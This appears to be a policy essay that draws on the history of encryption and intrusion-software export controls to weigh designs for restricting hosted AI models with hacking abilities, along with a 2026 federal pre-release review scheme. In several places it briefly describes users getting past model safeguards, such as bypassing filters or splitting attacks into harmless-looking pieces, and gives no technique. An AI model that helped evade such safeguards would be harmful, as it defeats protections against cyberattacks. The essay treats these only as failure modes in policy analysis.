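Under a similar rule for hosted models, developers would submit a model before release, and officials would have a fixed time to object. Private customers could then use it without proving their citizenship. The provider would report its largest foreign customers and apply for a licence to serve certain governments. Ordinary users would face a short delay.

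This approach would protect less well for AI models than it does for encryption. A reviewer can read the cipher and key length from a product's design, and these stay the same after the sale. But a reviewer has to test a model to learn its abilities, and users may find a way past its safeguards after the review, as Amazon's researchers did within days of Fable 5's release. Government buyers are also harder to spot. A ministry can't easily buy a telephone network in secret, but one of its officers can open an AI account as a private person.

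### The bank's certificate and the locked browser

In 1997 the Commerce Department approved a way to give foreigners strong encryption only for online banking. Microsoft (1997) announced that its export browser would contain 128-bit encryption but normally use 40 bits. When the browser connected to a bank whose server had a special digital certificate, it switched to 128 bits for that session. Customers didn't have to prove anything or know about the switch.

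Officials therefore only had to control who got certificates. According to the University of Cambridge's *Server Gated Cryptography*, a small number of approved authorities issued them to approved organisations. Microsoft explained that banks came first because the law already required them to keep transaction records, and they had a history of giving those records to investigators who made lawful requests. The government could accept strong encryption without key recovery because it could get the information from the banks instead.

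By March 1999, online merchants, insurers and health organisations in listed countries could get certificates too. *VeriSign OK'd for strong-crypto exports* (Cook, 1999) put the price at $895 a year, compared with $349 for an ordinary certificate. The certificates expired annually, so websites that relied on them were exposed to any change in the rules. Cook worked for a company that sold a competing product, but the prices are easy to believe because VeriSign had little competition. Its certificates worked only because browsers already recognised them, and a new competitor would have had to get millions of people to update their browsers.

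The lock did not hold for long. In February 1998 a group at fortify.net released a program that made Netscape's export browser use strong encryption with any site (McCullagh 1998, *Fortification*). The strong code was already in every copy, so the program only had to switch it on. But people had to find and install the program, and most users at the time kept whatever encryption their browser came with.

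Anthropic's two June models had a similar design, since Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with extra safeguards over its hacking abilities. A provider could extend this design by unlocking those abilities only for requests from an approved hospital or software company, which would be responsible for its own staff. Users can't alter a model on the provider's servers the way they could alter a browser, but they can look for prompts that get past the safeguards. If they find one, the provider can fix the fault for everyone at once, which Netscape could not do.

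### Security researchers and the 2015 draft

Controls on tools for breaking into computers are a closer precedent for AI models that find software flaws. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that agree on which goods to control, added controls on systems that create, deliver and communicate with "intrusion software", and on the technology for developing it. The term roughly means software that gets past a computer's defences to take data or run an outsider's instructions.

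The technology control caused the most trouble, because people who defend computers also study how to attack them. The American draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), counted unpublished research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them as technology for developing intrusion software. Companies would have needed a licence to export it anywhere but Canada, with almost no exceptions. Officials would normally have refused licences for items that could exploit flaws still unknown to the software's maker.

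The U.S. proposal drew almost 300 comments. Google's staff predicted that the company would need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences (TechCentral.ie's *Google critical of proposed security tool export controls*). Google (2015) wanted to be able to share information about intrusion software with its own engineers in any country. Representative Jim Langevin pointed out that under the deemed-export rule, a company would need a licence even for an employee to tell a foreign colleague in the next office about a flaw (Defense Daily's *Congressman, Industry and NGOs Warn U.S. Cyber Proposals on Wassenaar Too Broad*). Other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement had no such rule, and EFF noted that Britain's version of the control did not try to cover exploits.

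Some thought the draft was narrower. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* cited a June 2015 clarification from BIS and concluded that researchers would not need a licence to study or report vulnerabilities. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, replied in his comments that the clarification left the text broad and vague. Researchers had good reason to worry about vagueness, since they could face penalties if they misread the rule.

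BIS dropped the draft, and the United States went back to the other members. In December 2017 they agreed to exclude technology that people exchange to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. The Federal Register (2021) rule of 21 October put the revised control into American law, with a new exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The rule was delayed, as Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022) reports, and took effect on 7 March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

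Whether the exception applies depends on the destination, the recipient and the purpose. Suppose an American security company discovers a flaw in a router made in Shenzhen. It can explain to the manufacturer how an attack would work, because that is vulnerability disclosure. It can also discuss the attack with a Chinese engineer on its staff in Texas, because the limits on private recipients in China don't apply to deemed exports. But it needs a licence to sell an intrusion tool to a Chinese ministry, and it can't use the exception if it has reason to know that the recipient will attack a system without the owner's permission.

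### What happened to the trade in intrusion tools

Nobody seems to have measured whether the 2021 rule stopped a harmful sale or delayed a useful repair, and a company that abandons a sale because it can't work out the rules leaves no record. BIS predicted that the rule would have minimal impact because its scope was limited. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) predicted that the exception would help with only a narrow set of exports because it depended so heavily on the facts of each case.

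European exports of surveillance tools show that a licence requirement achieves little if officials are willing to grant the licences. The Correspondent's *How European spy technology falls into the wrong hands* found that EU governments had permitted at least 317 exports of such technology after the EU adopted its controls, about a third of them to countries rated "not free". These figures cover more than intrusion software, and they don't show how many sales the controls deterred.

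Buyers also found other sellers. A Carnegie Endowment study of the spyware market describes governments moving from older suppliers such as FinFisher and Hacking Team to NSO Group, Cytrox and Candiru. Some companies opened offices in EU countries that enforced the controls weakly. Better data may be slow to arrive. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that EU governments and the European Commission withhold licensing information, citing trade secrets and national security. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2026) still thinks export controls can prevent some dangerous transfers and make the market easier to oversee.

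The defensive exemption is the part most worth copying for AI, but it is harder to apply there. A company that sends a report to a router maker knows what the report is for, but an AI provider asked to find flaws in a piece of code may not be able to tell whether the request comes from the code's author or an attacker.

### Four designs for a hosted model

The table compares four designs that a government could apply to a hosted model.

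| Design | What the provider must know | Who is wrongly excluded | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-user list | Who each approved customer is, and whether somebody else is using the account | Small companies, volunteers and foreign defenders whom nobody has approved | An approved user misuses the access, or a thief takes over the account |
| Limit on one dangerous function | What each request is for | Programmers and defenders whose requests resemble an attack | Users get past the filter or split an attack into harmless-looking pieces |
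| Restriction on named organisations | Who owns and controls each customer | Harmless staff and subsidiaries of a listed organisation | The organisation uses a reseller, a front company or a new name |
| Published capability threshold with an expiry date | How the model scores on a specified test | Users of a model that crosses the threshold but adds little real danger | The test misses an ability, or officials renew the restriction by habit |

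An approved-user list works best when only a few organisations need the restricted ability. It is poorly suited to finding software flaws, because much of the world's software depends on small teams and unpaid volunteers. Under the list of 26 June, selected American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5. A list also gives power to whoever decides which users are on it.

Limiting one function of a model lets everyone keep using most of it, and the provider doesn't need to know anyone's nationality. But the filter also blocks some innocent requests, as Fable 5's users found when Anthropic tightened it. A provider can reduce this problem by combining the filter with a list of approved users, so that blocked cyber defenders can apply for access. OpenAI's vetted access to GPT-5.4-Cyber works roughly this way.

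Restrictions on named organisations affect the fewest ordinary users. They suit business customers because a provider can investigate who owns them. The headquarters test of November 2026 also relies on this. But ByteDance reportedly got round Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies. Like an identity check, a list of names would probably hinder large-scale copying more than it would hinder a spy who needs ten answers.

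A capability threshold determines only when a restriction begins, so a government would have to combine it with one of the other three designs. Publishing the threshold would give developers notice. The threshold also needs an expiry date, because thresholds become outdated, as the 40-bit limit on mass-market encryption did. A restriction on a model could lapse after six months unless officials justified renewing it, since open-weight models have recently taken about that long to catch up.

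Rasser proposes a detailed version of this, in which the remedy depends on the danger. A narrow bypass of the safeguards would lead to repair and monitoring, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. Officials would have 72 hours to check a claim and could then impose a temporary measure. They would have to publish written findings within 30 days, and the order would lapse if they missed a deadline. Seventy-two hours is very short for testing a model, but Rasser argues that officials would only be checking one specific claim against tests they had already run. Under this scheme, the Amazon report might have led to a new filter without a shutdown.

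### Any dangerous capability, or only a new one?

None of the four designs settles which abilities should be controlled. Hoefer distinguishes two tests for deciding this. Under a capability test, the government controls a model if it can do something dangerous. Under an incremental-risk test, the government controls a model only if it gives an adversary materially more than is already available elsewhere.

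The best argument for the capability test is that a government cannot take an ability back once it has spread, and the ability may spread before anyone can prove it is new. President Clinton took this approach in 1996, when he kept export controls on encryption even where comparable foreign products existed. The test is also easier to apply, because officials need to examine only one model.

The best argument for the incremental test is that withholding something an adversary can get elsewhere harms American companies and their customers for almost no gain. Anthropic defended Fable 5 with essentially this argument. A capability test could also cover nearly every leading model, since each can do something sensitive.

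Availability elsewhere is a matter of degree, however. Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack much less often than the strongest closed models. An official who asked only whether another model could complete the attack would miss that difference. Officials would also need to keep up with models around the world, and Hoefer doubts that agencies have the capacity. According to Rasser, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. Even so, it has carried out more than 40 evaluations, and its joint tests of Kimi K3 with Britain's AI Security Institute were the kind of comparison that the incremental test requires.

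The case for the incremental test is stronger for hosted models than for open weights. A provider can withdraw a hosted model, so a government that waits for evidence risks only what users learn in the meantime. It is easier to justify acting before there is proof when the weights will be published, because nobody can recall them afterward.

### Trusted partners and the unpublished framework

Since June 2026 the federal government has been building a system of early review and limited release. President Trump's order of 2 June invited developers to give officials a new model for up to 30 days of classified testing before other trusted partners received it. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The NSA, the Treasury and CISA share responsibility for setting up the tests. CISA, which protects civilian infrastructure,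 had lost a third of its staff. Commerce had only an advisory role in designing the tests.

OpenAI soon tried a limited release. On 26 June it previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It said officials had asked for the limit. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The public's wait of about 12 days was shorter than the Fable 5 shutdown and much less disruptive, because nobody had yet built products on the model.

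The administration reportedly completed its framework for such reviews in early August but did not publish it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore don't know which tests a model must pass, how officials choose between full and limited release, or whether a developer can appeal. The Brennan Center asked in June what would happen if the 30 days ran out before officials had finished or while they still disagreed with the developer. Under the published rules for the encryption exception, a company may export when the review period runs out.

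The scheme is formally voluntary, so a developer could presumably release a model over officials' objections. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that the action against Anthropic turned the invitation into a licence requirement in practice. It also warns of a hypothetical case in which a president gives friendly organisations early access to a powerful model and keeps it from their opponents. It accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, but wants Congress to require disclosure and let the courts review such decisions.

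Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. The government could keep the test questions classified and still publish the deadlines, the consequences of each result and the rules for choosing trusted partners.
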